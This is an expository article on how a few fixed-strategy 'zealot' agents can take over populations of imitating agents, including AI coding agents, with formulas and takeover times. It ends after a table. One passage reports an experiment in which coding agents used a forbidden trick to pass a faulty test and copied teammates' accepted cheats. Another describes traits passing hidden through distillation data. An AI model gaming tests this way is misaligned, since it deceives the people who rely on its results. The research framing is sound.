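# How a few fixed-policy agents can take over a population of imitating AI agents, and how long it takes

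## What a zealot is, how imitation works, and what counts as a takeover

A zealot is an agent that never changes its strategy, placed among agents that copy one another. Physicists who model opinions and theorists who model evolution have studied zealots since the early 2000s, mostly with equations and simulations, to learn how far a few of them can shift the rest of the population. The question now matters in practice because AI agents increasingly read and reuse one another's work.

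For example, a company might have 100 coding agents that can each use one of two working methods, A or B. All of them start on B, but each occasionally looks at how another agent works and may switch. The company then adds 20 zealots, which are agents with fixed instructions to use A. The original 100 are ordinary agents, meaning they can change strategy by copying or learning. The population is well-mixed if every agent is equally likely to meet or copy any other.

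Two easily confused measures describe how common zealots are. The zealot ratio, m, is the number of zealots (M) divided by the number of ordinary agents (N). The zealot share, p, is the number of zealots divided by the number of all agents, so p = m/(1 + m). With 20 zealots and 100 ordinary agents, m is 0.2 and p is 20/120, or 16.7%. The two measures are nearly equal when zealots are few, but a ratio of 1 means that only half of all agents are zealots. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (Nakajima and Masuda, 2013) uses the ratio, while *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) uses the share.

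The meaning of "zealot" has changed. Mobilia introduced the term in 2003, in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, for an individual biased towards one opinion. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) points out that such a zealot need not be fully committed. By 2007, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner were using the word in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* for a voter who never changes opinion, which is the usual sense today. The terms "committed", "stubborn" and "inflexible" agents generally refer to the same thing.

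### Five ways to copy

An imitation rule determines whom an ordinary agent copies, and when. In the simplest rule, the voter model, a randomly chosen agent adopts the strategy of a second randomly chosen agent, regardless of how well that strategy works. If the first agent is a zealot, nothing changes. In the company of 120, the first ordinary agent to update has a one in six chance of copying a zealot and switching to A.

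In the Moran process, which comes from population genetics, more successful individuals are more likely to be copied. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) compares the selection to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have wider slots. In the original version, the individual selected by the wheel produces a copy of itself, which replaces a random member of the population. Nakajima and Masuda reverse the order. They pick an ordinary agent at random, then spin the wheel over everyone, including zealots, to select the agent that the ordinary agent will copy. Agents that perform poorly are less likely to be copied, but they usually still can be.

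Under pairwise comparison an agent looks at a single peer and switches with a probability that rises with the payoff gap. The common form is the Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical physics:

$$\text{chance of switching} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w(\text{peer's payoff} - \text{own payoff})}}$$

With w = 1, an agent has a 73% chance of adopting the strategy of a peer that earns one unit more than it does, and a 27% chance if the peer earns one unit less. With w = 5, those chances are 99.3% and 0.7%.

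An agent that follows the "copy the best" rule adopts the strategy of the top scorer among everyone it can see. Traulsen and Hauert describe a similar rule, "imitate the better", in which an agent switches to a better strategy however small the gain. Neither rule ever leads an agent to copy a worse performer, so an agent never copies a zealot that scores lower than it does.

The last rule, follow the majority, ignores payoffs and considers only how many agents use each strategy. Kitching and colleagues study a smooth version in which the chance of adopting a strategy depends on its share of the population raised to a power q. This is the voter model when q = 1, while a higher q exaggerates majorities and a lower q favours minorities. With q = 3, the one in six chance from the example drops to one in 216. Conformity strength is the general name for how steeply an agent's choice follows the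 majority it sees.

For the rules that use payoffs, the corresponding parameter is selection strength, w, which sets how much success counts in the choice of whom to copy. In the Moran process, fitness equals 1 − w + w × payoff. If one agent earns 1 and another earns 2, the second agent's slot on the wheel is twice as wide at w = 1 but only 10% wider at w = 0.1, where the fitnesses are 1.0 and 1.1. At w = 0 the slots are equal, and the process is the voter model again. In the Fermi rule, w can be any non-negative number, and very large values turn the rule into "imitate the better". A w of 0.5 therefore means different things under the two rules.

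*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies intensity of selection to AI, describing it as how quickly agents adopt the successful behaviour of their peers, or how quickly users and developers adopt, discard and replace the agents themselves. This description combines the speed of copying with how much success influences it, which are separate in the models. If an agent copies every minute regardless of its peers' success, the intensity of selection, w, is still zero.

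### Three games

In most of this literature, payoffs come from a two-player game. Nakajima and Masuda let every agent play every other agent, including zealots, and use each agent's average payoff. Three games cover most cases. In the first two, A stands for cooperation and B for defection. The table gives the payoff to the first-named player, using parameter values from Nakajima and Masuda. The last column applies their copying rule at w = 1 to the company above, with all 100 ordinary agents playing B and 20 zealots playing A.

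| Game | A meets A | A meets B | B meets A | B meets B | Chance that the first agent to update picks up A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 13.7% |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 31.5% |
| Coordination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.7% |

For comparison, the voter model gives 16.7%.

In the prisoner's dilemma the defector does better against a cooperator and no worse against another defector. Think of tidying a shared test environment after use: everyone benefits, and whoever skips the chore saves time. Without zealots, cooperation tends to die out. (The textbook version, as Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, set it out, also makes a lone cooperator strictly worse off than a pair of defectors. Here both get zero.)

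Snowdrift is named after two drivers stuck behind a drift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. The best choice is the opposite of the other player's, so the rarer strategy does well. With these numbers, a large population without zealots settles at half cooperators and half defectors. Zealots spread A quickly at first, which is consistent with the 31.5%, but A becomes harder to spread once it is common.

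In a coordination game, by contrast, agents earn more by matching each other, as with a file format, and neither option is better in itself. Once more than half the population uses one strategy, the rest tend to switch to it. A few zealots for the minority format earn almost nothing at first, so hardly any agents copy them, but if their format passes the tipping point, imitation spreads it to the others.

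### Why even one zealot wins in the end

Without zealots, a new strategy A that is exactly as good as the existing strategy B can still spread from one agent to everyone by chance. Traulsen and Hauert give the probability as 1/N, which is 1% in a population of 100. Otherwise A dies out, and if agents change only by copying, it cannot return because nobody is left to copy it from.

If that one agent is a zealot, A can no longer die out, because the zealot keeps using it, but B still can. The number of ordinary agents on A moves up or down by one at a time. It can always rise again from zero, but once it reaches N, every agent uses A, no one has B to copy, and the number stays at N. That state is takeover, or fixation in the technical literature. From any starting point there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of an unbroken run of switches all the way to N, so given unlimited time, takeover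 eventually happens. Nakajima and Masuda call the outcome trivial for this reason, and they hold that it applies to a single cooperating zealot even in the prisoner's dilemma.

The argument is sound but it leans on three conditions, and real agents could break any of them.

For a takeover to last, all the zealots must hold the same opinion. Kitching and colleagues note that with zealots on both sides, the ordinary agents may reach consensus for a while, but can always leave it by copying an opposing zealot. Mobilia and colleagues found that even one zealot on each side of a well-mixed voter model makes every possible split of the voters equally likely in the long run, however large the population. Adding more zealots in equal numbers keeps the population closer to an even split.

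Agents must also change only by copying, because if they sometimes switch on their own, B keeps coming back. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) finds that the most common state is still unanimity for the zealots' side when such switching is rare, but a mixture favouring that side when it is more frequent. Language-model agents do switch on their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of coding agents problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. In the first round, with no teammate's work to read, 133 of 408 agents cheated.

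Finally, the rule must leave some chance of copying the zealots even while they are unpopular or unsuccessful. Strict versions of copy the best and follow the majority leave none, so a small group of zealots with low payoffs may never take over under those rules. The same can happen in the Moran process with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and w = 1, where a lone zealot among defectors earns exactly zero and so is never copied. Adding a second zealot or setting w below 1 makes copying possible. It is hard to tell from data whether an AI model's copying rate is exactly zero. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to copy an accepted cheat in all 84 of Vaid's trials, which rules out a rate much above 4% but can't distinguish 1% from zero. That difference matters little over a few runs, but the argument that zealots eventually take over requires a rate above zero.

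### Eventual, fast and lasting

People tend to run three claims together when they say that a committed minority "takes over".

Eventual takeover is what the argument above establishes. It puts no limit on how long anyone has to wait.

A takeover is fast if the population flips within some useful time. Time is best measured in rounds, where a round is as many update steps as there are ordinary agents, so that each updates once on average. The number of rounds varies enormously with the imitation rule, the game, the selection strength and the zealot share. Kitching and colleagues computed a wait of about 10^50 rounds for a population of 100 with majority-type copying (q = 3) and few zealots. Even at a billion rounds per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. An observer would instead see a plateau, a long-lived mixed state in which the zealots' strategy has spread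 part of the way and stopped. Critical mass is the smallest zealot share that flips the population within a stated time, so a critical mass given without a time doesn't mean much.

Lock-in is the persistence of the zealots' strategy after the zealots are gone. Suppose all 100 ordinary agents have adopted A and the company withdraws its 20 zealots. If agents only copy, A stays forever, even in the prisoner's dilemma, because no agent is left playing B. This lock-in follows directly from the assumption that agents only copy. Traulsen and Hauert distinguish dynamics in which an extinct strategy never reappears from "innovative" dynamics in which it can. If one agent tries B again in the prisoner's dilemma, it earns 1.2 while the others earn just under 1, so B has a good chance of spreading back. In the coordination game it earns nothing, and A most likely survives. So once agents can innovate,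 lock-in depends on the game, and a takeover that took few rounds may also be reversed in few rounds.

The three claims need different evidence. An experiment that stops after 50 rounds can count against a fast takeover but not against an eventual one. It has no bearing on lock-in unless someone removes the zealots and keeps observing the population.

### How AI agents might copy one another

This matters for AI only if AI agents imitate, and in particular if they imitate success. They might do so in at least four ways, which don't all resemble the same imitation rule.

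The most direct route is reading peers' work in context. Vaid's agents could open a shared record of teammates' code, with each entry marked accepted or rejected. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 96% of agents copied it. When a single line was added to report that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still did. Approval clearly mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), groups of 16 language-model agents searched a grid for high payoffs while seeing the choices and scores of three neighbours. The agents' copying tracked where the neighbours were much more than how well they scored. This evidence suggests that the route resembles the voter model, or pairwise comparison at a fairly low w. A zealot here would be an agent whose instructions override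 whatever it reads.

Agents can also share a memory or a library of skills, which are files of instructions and code that an agent loads when needed. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects records of use from many users' agents, drafts improved skills, tests each draft overnight against the current version and sends only the winners to everyone. This is close to copy the best, and would make zealots nearly powerless unless their version won the test. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), an agent can see one peer's latest skill and its training score, which is nearer to pairwise comparison. Public skill collections seem much less selective. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,470 published skills and found that 66.8% had at least one near-copy, and that 95.3% of the matching pairs were by different authors.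 Within the families of copies analysed by name, 67% of the skills had a higher-quality variant, so many inferior copies stay in circulation.

Operators, the people and firms that run agents, can switch to whatever model or prompt does best. Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many competing models, gives some idea of how readily they switch. *State of AI* (2026) found that capable new open models could win significant usage there within weeks. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, and closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled 23% by July 2026. The second group is slightly narrower, so the comparison is rough. This switching resembles pairwise comparison with a high w, at least for these customers. *The Economic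 Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) cautions that OpenRouter's buyers are developers who want the option to switch, and that large firms with tested integrations probably move more slowly. An operator that never changes model would be a zealot.

The slowest route is training on winners' output. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on text from a stronger "teacher", and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that practitioners already do this with strong competing models. This is almost literally the Moran process, in which a successful parent's offspring displace something else. Distillation might also pass on traits besides the strategy being copied. None of the five rules allows for this, since each assumes that an agent copies one strategy and nothing more. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in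 Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how to test it. The experimenters tell a teacher to love owls, have it write sequences of numbers, filter out anything that refers to owls, and train a student from the same base model on what remains. Earlier experiments of this kind found that traits can pass through such data. *Imprinting* (2026) examines whether a teacher's tendencies also carry over in ordinary distillation, where the student learns from correct answers to reasoning and knowledge questions. If they do, a fixed habit could spread because its owner is good at something unrelated.

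## Theory when agents copy regardless of success

Payoffs neither help nor hinder zealots in the voter model. This makes it the easiest case for studying how long a takeover takes, and the time can be calculated exactly.

### The mean takeover time

First-step analysis finds the average wait from any state by splitting it into one step and the wait that remains afterwards. Let i be the number of ordinary agents already on A. At each step one random ordinary agent copies one random member of the whole population, zealots included. The number i rises by one if the first agent is on B and the agent it copies is on A, and falls by one in the opposite case. The chances are

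$$T^+ = \frac{N-i}{N}\cdot\frac{i+M}{N+M}, \qquad T^- = \frac{i}{N}\cdot\frac{N-i}{N+M}$$

Otherwise nothing changes. If t(i) is the average number of steps left until takeover, then

$$t(i) = 1 + T^+\,t(i+1) + T^-\,t(i-1) + (1 - T^+ - T^-)\,t(i)$$

The 1 is the step just taken, and the other terms are the waits from wherever that step led. To solve the equation, write s(i) for t(i) − t(i+1), which is the average time to get from i converts to i+1 for the first time. The equation then shrinks to

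$$T^+\,s(i) = 1 + T^-\,s(i-1)$$

When there are no converts, T⁻ is zero, so s(0) = (N+M)/M. Each later s(i) follows from the one before, and the sum of all the s(i) is the takeover time.

In the company with 100 ordinary agents and 20 zealots, the first convert takes 6 steps on average and the hundredth takes about 218. The end is slow because hardly anyone is left to convert, so most steps pick an agent that already uses A. The total is 2,131 steps, or 21 rounds, and the last ten converts account for more than two-fifths of it.

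Nakajima and Masuda give the general solution of this recursion for any payoffs. When copying ignores payoffs, it simplifies to two short formulas. With one zealot, the mean takeover time from a standing start is

$$N(N+1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N^2}\right) \text{ steps}$$

and with two or more it is

$$\frac{N(N+M)}{M-1}\,\bigl[H(M-1) + H(N) - H(N+M-1)\bigr] \text{ steps}$$

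where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. (The neutral-case sum printed in their preprint has a slip in an index, so it doesn't reproduce these values.) Dividing by N converts steps to rounds:

| Zealots | Rounds, 100 ordinary agents | Rounds, 10,000 ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| A single zealot | 165 | 16,450 |
| Zealot share 9.1% | 34 | 81 |
| Zealot share 16.7% | 21 | 48 |
| Zealot share 50% | 9 | 18 |

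A single zealot needs about 1.6 rounds per ordinary agent to take over, so the time grows in proportion to the population. If the zealots instead keep the same share p as the population grows, takeover takes roughly (ln(pN) + 0.58)/p rounds, which barely rises with size. Fudolig and Esguerra (2014) used the same method in *Analytic treatment of consensus achievement in the single-type zealotry voter model* and also found that the time scales with population size and, once there are many zealots, falls as a power of their number.

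*Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) reports that without zealots, a population split evenly between two opinions takes N ln 2 rounds to agree, or 69 rounds for 100 agents. A single newcomer's strategy either takes over or disappears in about ln N rounds, and it almost always disappears. In the rare cases where it takes over, the average time is 99 rounds in Nakajima and Masuda's baseline. A lone zealot takes longer, at 165 rounds, but is certain to win eventually. Its time is longer because it includes all the early failures after which the zealot starts again.

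### Why there is no threshold

Subtracting T⁻ from T⁺ shows which way the population tends to move:

$$T^+ - T^- = \frac{N-i}{N}\cdot\frac{M}{N+M}$$

This is the unconverted fraction of ordinary agents times the zealot share. Copying among ordinary agents cancels out, because an agent on A is exactly as likely to copy one on B as the reverse. Only the effect of the zealots remains. It is positive however few zealots there are, as long as some ordinary agents are unconverted, so there is no critical share below which it reverses.

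The same subtraction shows that the average unconverted fraction is multiplied by about e^(−p) each round, a rate that also follows from the equations of Mobilia and colleagues when all the zealots are on one side. With p at 16.7%, half of the ordinary agents have converted after about 4 rounds and nine-tenths after about 14. If takeover means converting a large majority rather than every agent, it therefore happens well before the 21 rounds in the table. This model has a critical mass only relative to a time limit. For 10,000 ordinary agents and a limit of 81 rounds, it is 9.1%. The figure changes smoothly with the limit, and no particular value is a tipping point.

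### One zealot on a lattice

The models so far let any agent copy any other. Mobilia (2003) studied the effect of one zealot on an infinite lattice where agents copy only their nearest neighbours. The zealot can adopt a neighbour's opinion, but it spontaneously returns to its preferred one at a fixed rate. The other agents start evenly divided.

Whether every agent eventually adopts the zealot's opinion depends on the dimension of the lattice. On a line, they all do, and the remaining disagreement at any given site shrinks with time t as 1/√t. On a plane, they also all do, but the disagreement shrinks extremely slowly, as 1/ln t. In three dimensions, the population never fully adopts the zealot's opinion. The zealot's influence fades with distance r as 1/r, and it fades faster in higher dimensions. For one choice of return rate, Mobilia calculates that an agent about three sites away ends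 up with the zealot's opinion 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% without the zealot. If the zealot never changes its opinion, the same formula gives only about 55%.

The lattice's dimension matters because an agent's current opinion can be traced back along a random walk, first to the neighbour it came from, then to that neighbour's source, and so on. On a line or a plane, a random walk eventually visits every site, so each walk reaches the zealot. In three dimensions, a walk can drift away for good, so some never reach the zealot.

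This doesn't contradict the certain takeover of a finite population, where every trail eventually reaches the zealot. In finite populations the ranking of dimensions reverses, and takeover is faster in higher dimensions. Mobilia estimates that the time for one zealot's influence to fill a lattice of n agents grows as n² on a line, as n ln n on a plane and as n in three or more dimensions, the last matching the well-mixed result. So a zealot is certain to take over a long chain of agents that each read only the next one's work, but for large populations this takes longer than on a plane or in higher dimensions.

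### Zealots on both sides

A single zealot for B prevents a lasting takeover by A but has much less effect on A's average support. Mobilia and colleagues show that each option's average support in the population settles at its share of the zealots. If 162 zealots in a population of 1,000 back A and 18 back B, about 90% of the ordinary agents are on A at a typical moment. In the company, one B zealot against twenty for A would leave A with about 95% of the others. Keeping B's average support at half would take as many zealots for B as there are for A.

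The population keeps fluctuating around that average, with a spread proportional to 1/√Z, where Z is the number of zealots. Their share of the population hardly affects the spread. With 100 zealots on each side in a population of 1,000, the split among the ordinary agents typically strays about 4 percentage points from even. Mobilia and colleagues expect the wait for a given departure from an even split to grow exponentially with Z, so even a modest majority becomes very rare once zealots are numerous. The share of zealots needed to hold a population near a fixed mix therefore shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

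The effect of zealots also depends on where they are placed. When Mobilia and colleagues put two opposed zealots next to each other on a square lattice, their effects largely cancelled, and the population spent most of its time near unanimity for one side or the other. This tendency disappeared when the two were as far apart as possible.

### When two agents have to agree

All of these results assume that an agent's chance of switching to a strategy is exactly proportional to how many others use it. A small change to that assumption produces a threshold.

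Suppose an ordinary agent consults two randomly chosen agents and switches only if both use the other strategy. Let x be the number of converts as a fraction of all agents, p the zealot share and b = 1 − p − x the fraction still on B. Switches to A happen at rate b(x + p)², since both agents consulted must be on A, and switches to B happen at rate xb². The two rates balance when

$$2x^2 + (3p - 1)x + p^2 = 0$$

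This has real solutions only if 1 − 6p + p² is not negative, which means p is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above that share, A gains on average from every starting point. Below it, there are two balance points. The lower one is a plateau that the population keeps returning to, and the upper one is a tipping point that it can pass only by chance.

The company's share of 16.7% is just under the threshold. Its plateau is at 10 converts and its tipping point at 20. First-step analysis works as before, with the new rates, and the results for larger populations come from the standard approximation for escape from a plateau:

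| Ordinary agents | Zealot share | Rounds, copying one agent | Rounds, copying two that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7% | 21 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 16.7% | 34 | roughly 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 16.7% | 48 | roughly 40 trillion |
| 10,000 | 20% | 41 | about 27 |

In a population of 100, the threshold is hardly visible because random fluctuations soon carry the population from 10 converts to 20. In a population of 10,000, the corresponding fluctuation would have to add 1,000 converts against the average trend, which in practice never happens. At that size, raising the zealot share from 16.7% to 20% shortens the takeover from never happening to 27 rounds. Above the threshold, takeover is even faster under the stricter rule than under the voter model, because the preference for majorities helps the zealots once they have a majority.

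*Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots* (Mobilia, 2015) covers the general case in which q agents must all agree before another agent copies them. The critical zealot share is 17.2% for q = 2, 25% for q = 3, 29.5% for q = 4 and 32.6% for q = 5. Below that share, the takeover time grows exponentially with population size.

He also put zealots on both sides. If their share is below a critical level, the population swings between near-unanimity on one side and near-unanimity on the other, whereas the voter model hovers around a mix. In single simulation runs with 20% of agents committed to each side and q = 2, the first complete swing came at about time 625 for 100 agents and about 200,000 for 300 agents, where one unit of time is one attempted update per agent. A slight imbalance among the zealots also has a much larger effect than in the voter model. With 41 zealots against 39 in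 a population of 200, the larger side would average 51% in the voter model, but under this rule it dominates most of the time, and its advantage grows exponentially with the population.

### Rules that favour minorities

In Kitching and colleagues' power rule, which they call nonlinear social impact, q can be any positive number, not only a whole number. A threshold exists only when q is above 1. At q = 1, any share of zealots is enough to guarantee consensus, but when q is below 1, no share guarantees it in a very large population.

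The last result arises because, when q is below 1, the rule favours whichever strategy is in the minority. The zealots' strategy therefore spreads quickly at first, but once more than half the population uses it, the rule favours B instead. If q is 0.5 and the zealot share is 16.7%, the equations of Kitching and colleagues give a plateau with about 57% of the ordinary agents converted. When q is above 1, the rule favours the majority, so the zealots' strategy has difficulty spreading while it is rare but completes its takeover easily once it is common.

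They also give a test for whether near-unanimity for the zealots' side will hold against a few dissenters in a large population. If f(x) is the influence of a group that makes up a share x of the population, the condition is

$$(1-p)\,f'(0) < 1$$

where f′(0) is the influence per head of a very small group. In other words, each dissenter must win over less than one other agent, on average, before switching back. In the voter model f′(0) is 1, so any zealots at all satisfy the condition. For q below 1 the influence per head of a tiny group is unlimited, and no zealot share short of the whole population is enough.

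Even then, a finite population eventually reaches unanimity. Kitching and colleagues calculated how long this takes for 100 agents. With q = 0.8, the time falls smoothly as zealots are added, whereas with q = 3 it rises steeply below the critical share.

It would help to know which case real agents fall under, but the evidence Kitching and colleagues cite for people is mixed. The psychologist Bibb Latané, who first proposed that influence scales as a power of group size, reported exponents of about 0.24 and 0.46 in experiments. Work on how languages gain and lose speakers suggested 1.31, though it measured quite different behaviour. In Kitching and colleagues' formula, 1.31 gives a critical share of about 7%, while either of Latané's values gives none. Even a small difference in the measured exponent can therefore change whether the formula predicts a critical share, if it moves the exponent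 from one side of 1 to the other.

### The naming game

The best-known threshold comes from the naming game, a model of how a population settles on a shared word for something, which researchers have since had language models play. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied the version with two words, A and B. Each agent keeps a list that holds A, B or both. One interaction goes as follows:

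1. A random agent becomes the speaker and a second random agent the listener.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, choosing at random if it has both.
3. If the listener doesn't have that word, it adds it to its list.
4. If the listener already has the word, the exchange succeeds, and both agents delete everything else from their lists.

Zealots hold only A, speak and listen like everyone else, and never change their lists. All the ordinary agents start with only B.

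When an agent that uses B hears A from a zealot, it keeps both words. If the next word it hears is A, it drops B and has converted. If the next word is B, it drops A and returns to using only B. It can also drop a word after speaking, because the speaker also updates after a success. When nearly everyone uses B, the next word is nearly always B. First exposures to A therefore happen at a rate proportional to p, and only a fraction of order p of them lead to conversion, so the number of converts is proportional to p². The rule where two agents must agree also gives a factor of p², while the voter model gives only a factor of p because one exposure is enough.

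For a very large population, Xie and colleagues write the shares of agents holding only A, only B and both as n_A, n_B and n_AB, with the zealots counted separately, and track them with

$$\frac{dn_A}{dt} = -n_A n_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}\,n_A + \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,n_{AB}$$

$$\frac{dn_B}{dt} = -n_A n_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}\,n_B - p\,n_B$$

The last terms come from the zealots. An agent with both words converts to A whenever a zealot speaks to it. When it speaks to a zealot, it converts only if it says A, which happens half the time. Together these give the factor of 3/2. The final term of the second equation represents B users hearing A from a zealot and adding it to their lists.

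Setting both rates to zero gives the plateau. At a zealot share of 5%, about 89% of all agents hold only B, 5.5% hold both words and less than 1% have converted. As the zealot share p rises, the plateau shifts gradually until it meets the tipping point at p = 9.789% and both vanish. This threshold is the source of the "10% rule" for committed minorities. Just below it, 65% of agents hold only B, and just above it, that number eventually drops to zero.

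The time to consensus changes just as sharply, growing exponentially with the number of agents below the critical share and only logarithmically above it. Xie and colleagues define one unit of time as a number of interactions equal to the number of agents, including zealots. This unit differs slightly from a round because each interaction involves two agents and may change both, but the difference doesn't affect whether growth is exponential or logarithmic.

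*Minority Rules* (2011), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's announcement of the result, quotes co-author Boleslaw Szymanski as saying that below 10% there is "no visible progress" and that the wait is comparable to the age of the universe. This holds for large populations but is too strong for small ones. The exponential rate at which the wait grows with population size shrinks towards zero near the threshold, roughly as the 1.65th power of the distance from it. Xie and colleagues also calculated where a population of 100 with a committed share of 9% spends its time before consensus. They found two peaks, one at the plateau and one close to consensus, so a group of that size can evidently cross the gap. The announcement compares the result with the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt, but this is an analogy, since nobody measured the share of committed people there or showed that opinions spread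 by this rule.

Opposing zealots raise the threshold but don't remove it. In *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2012) gave both words committed supporters. For every share committed to B, they found a critical share for A, above which A becomes dominant in a time that grows only logarithmically with the population. Because both words keep their committed supporters, the population never reaches full consensus, as in the voter model with zealots on both sides. They also note that the voter model shows no such abrupt change in dominance as the two committed shares vary.

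### How firm is the 10%?

The naming game still has a threshold under many changes to its rules. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two adjustable parameters and found a critical share, below which consensus takes exponential time and above which it takes logarithmic time. However, *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation* (2016) analyses a broad class of models and finds that only some have a critical density of zealots. In others, consensus follows even at low densities.

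The existence of a threshold is much more stable across models than its value. According to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), the critical share of committed agents falls from about 10% to about 7% if only the listener updates after a successful exchange. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when agents differ in how committed they are.

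The most extreme case is in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), which simulates the game in groups of two to five instead of pairs, using contacts that wearable sensors recorded among 327 people in a French high school. A group could settle on a word only if all its members knew it. The simulation also made agents less ready to settle when they could, by setting the parameter for this to 0.336 instead of 1. In the run shown, a single zealot, 0.3% of the population, overturned the established word. A plausible reason is that hesitant agents keep both words for longer, which gives them more time to hear A again before the majority pulls them back to B.

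## Exact takeover times when agents copy success

When agents copy success, the game's payoffs can delay the zealots' takeover almost indefinitely or let a single zealot take over quickly. Nakajima and Masuda derived the exact takeover time for any two-player game with two strategies, so we can use their model to tell which happens in a given game.

### The model

Let a and b be what an agent on A earns against an A and against a B, and let c and d be what an agent on B earns against an A and against a B. With i converts among N ordinary agents, plus M zealots on A, the average payoffs of the two strategies are

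$$F_A = \frac{(i+M-1)\,a + (N-i)\,b}{N+M-1}, \qquad F_B = \frac{(i+M)\,c + (N-i-1)\,d}{N+M-1}$$

The −1 appears because nobody plays against themselves. Under their version of the Moran process at w = 1, the number of converts rises or falls by one with chances

$$T^+ = \frac{N-i}{N}\cdot\frac{(i+M)F_A}{(i+M)F_A+(N-i)F_B}, \qquad T^- = \frac{i}{N}\cdot\frac{(N-i)F_B}{(i+M)F_A+(N-i)F_B}$$

These are the voter model's chances, except that each side's headcount is weighted by its payoff. In the company's prisoner's dilemma, the 20 cooperating zealots at first earn 0.16 on average, compared with 0.20 for the defectors, which leads to the 13.7% chance of a first conversion given earlier.

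First-step analysis works as before. Starting from no converts, the mean takeover time in steps is

$$t_0 = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} q_j \sum_{k=0}^{j} \frac{1}{T_k^+\,q_k}, \qquad q_k = \prod_{l=1}^{k}\frac{T_l^-}{T_l^+}, \qquad q_0 = 1$$

The quantity q is a running product of the odds against moving up. It stays small if the population tends to move towards A, but can become extremely large if it tends to move away.

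### Three kinds of drift

The difference between T⁺ and T⁻ has the same sign as (i+M)F_A − iF_B. In a large population, with y = i/N as the converted fraction of the ordinary agents and m as the zealot ratio, that sign is the sign of

$$f(y) = (y+m)\bigl[(y+m)a+(1-y)b\bigr] - y\bigl[(y+m)c+(1-y)d\bigr]$$

When f is positive, A gains on average. With no converts, f equals m(ma + b), which is positive whenever the zealots earn anything, so they always win over some of the others.

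When nearly everyone has converted, f has the same sign as (1+m)a − c. This is the test for near-unanimity from Kitching and colleagues with a payoff ratio added. A lone dissenter wins over c/((1+m)a) = (1−p)c/a others on average before its next update, and dissent dies out if that number is below one.

Since f is quadratic, it can cross zero at most twice, and Nakajima and Masuda sort all games into three cases:

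- In case (i), f is positive everywhere. The population moves steadily towards A, and takeover needs on the order of N ln N steps, or ln N rounds. The logarithm comes from the last few holdouts, as it does in the voter model.
- In case (ii), c exceeds (1+m)a, so f starts positive and ends negative. The population settles at the crossing point, which is a plateau. Prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games behave like this when zealots are few.
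- In case (iii), f is positive at both ends but negative in between. There is a plateau at the first crossing and a tipping point at the second. Coordination games behave like this when zealots are few.

With a plateau, whether or not there is a tipping point above it, Nakajima and Masuda find that takeover needs on the order of √N exp(γN) steps, where γ is a positive constant that depends on the payoffs and the zealot ratio. (If there is a tipping point, working out both sums gives N in front of the exponential instead of √N. The exponential swamps either.)

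### Why the wait is exponential

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 1, 0, T and 0, the temptation T is the amount a defector earns from a cooperator. When payoffs have their full effect (w = 1), f factors into (y+m)(m − (T−1)y), so the plateau is at y = m/(T−1). For T = 1.2 and one zealot per ten ordinary agents (m = 0.1), half of the ordinary agents cooperate at the plateau.

Above the plateau, a step down is more likely than a step up, but only a little. The ratio T⁻/T⁺ is 1.2y/(y + 0.1), which is 1.06 when three-quarters have converted and 1.09 near the top. In a population of 1,000, however, the climb from the plateau to takeover takes 500 net steps, and the odds against each of them multiply. Their product is about e^(γN), with

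$$\gamma = \int_{0.5}^{1} \ln\frac{1.2\,y}{y+0.1}\,dy \approx 0.0264$$

For N = 1,000 that comes to about 290 billion. Doubling the population doubles the number of steps but leaves the ratios unchanged, so it squares the product. If there is a tipping point, the integral stops there, because beyond it the drift carries the population to takeover.

Nakajima and Masuda fitted the constant in front for this example and obtained 400√N exp(γN) steps. For 100 ordinary agents, solving the exact recursion gives 578 rounds, while the fitted formula gives 560. The other entries below for 100 agents are exact, and the rest come from the fitted formula or standard large-population approximations.

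| Zealot ratio (share) | Rounds, 100 ordinary agents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (9.1%) | 578 | about 3.7 trillion | about 10^115 |
| 0.2 (16.7%) | 53 | about 160 | about 490 |
| 0.3 (23.1%) | 29 | about 50 | about 80 |

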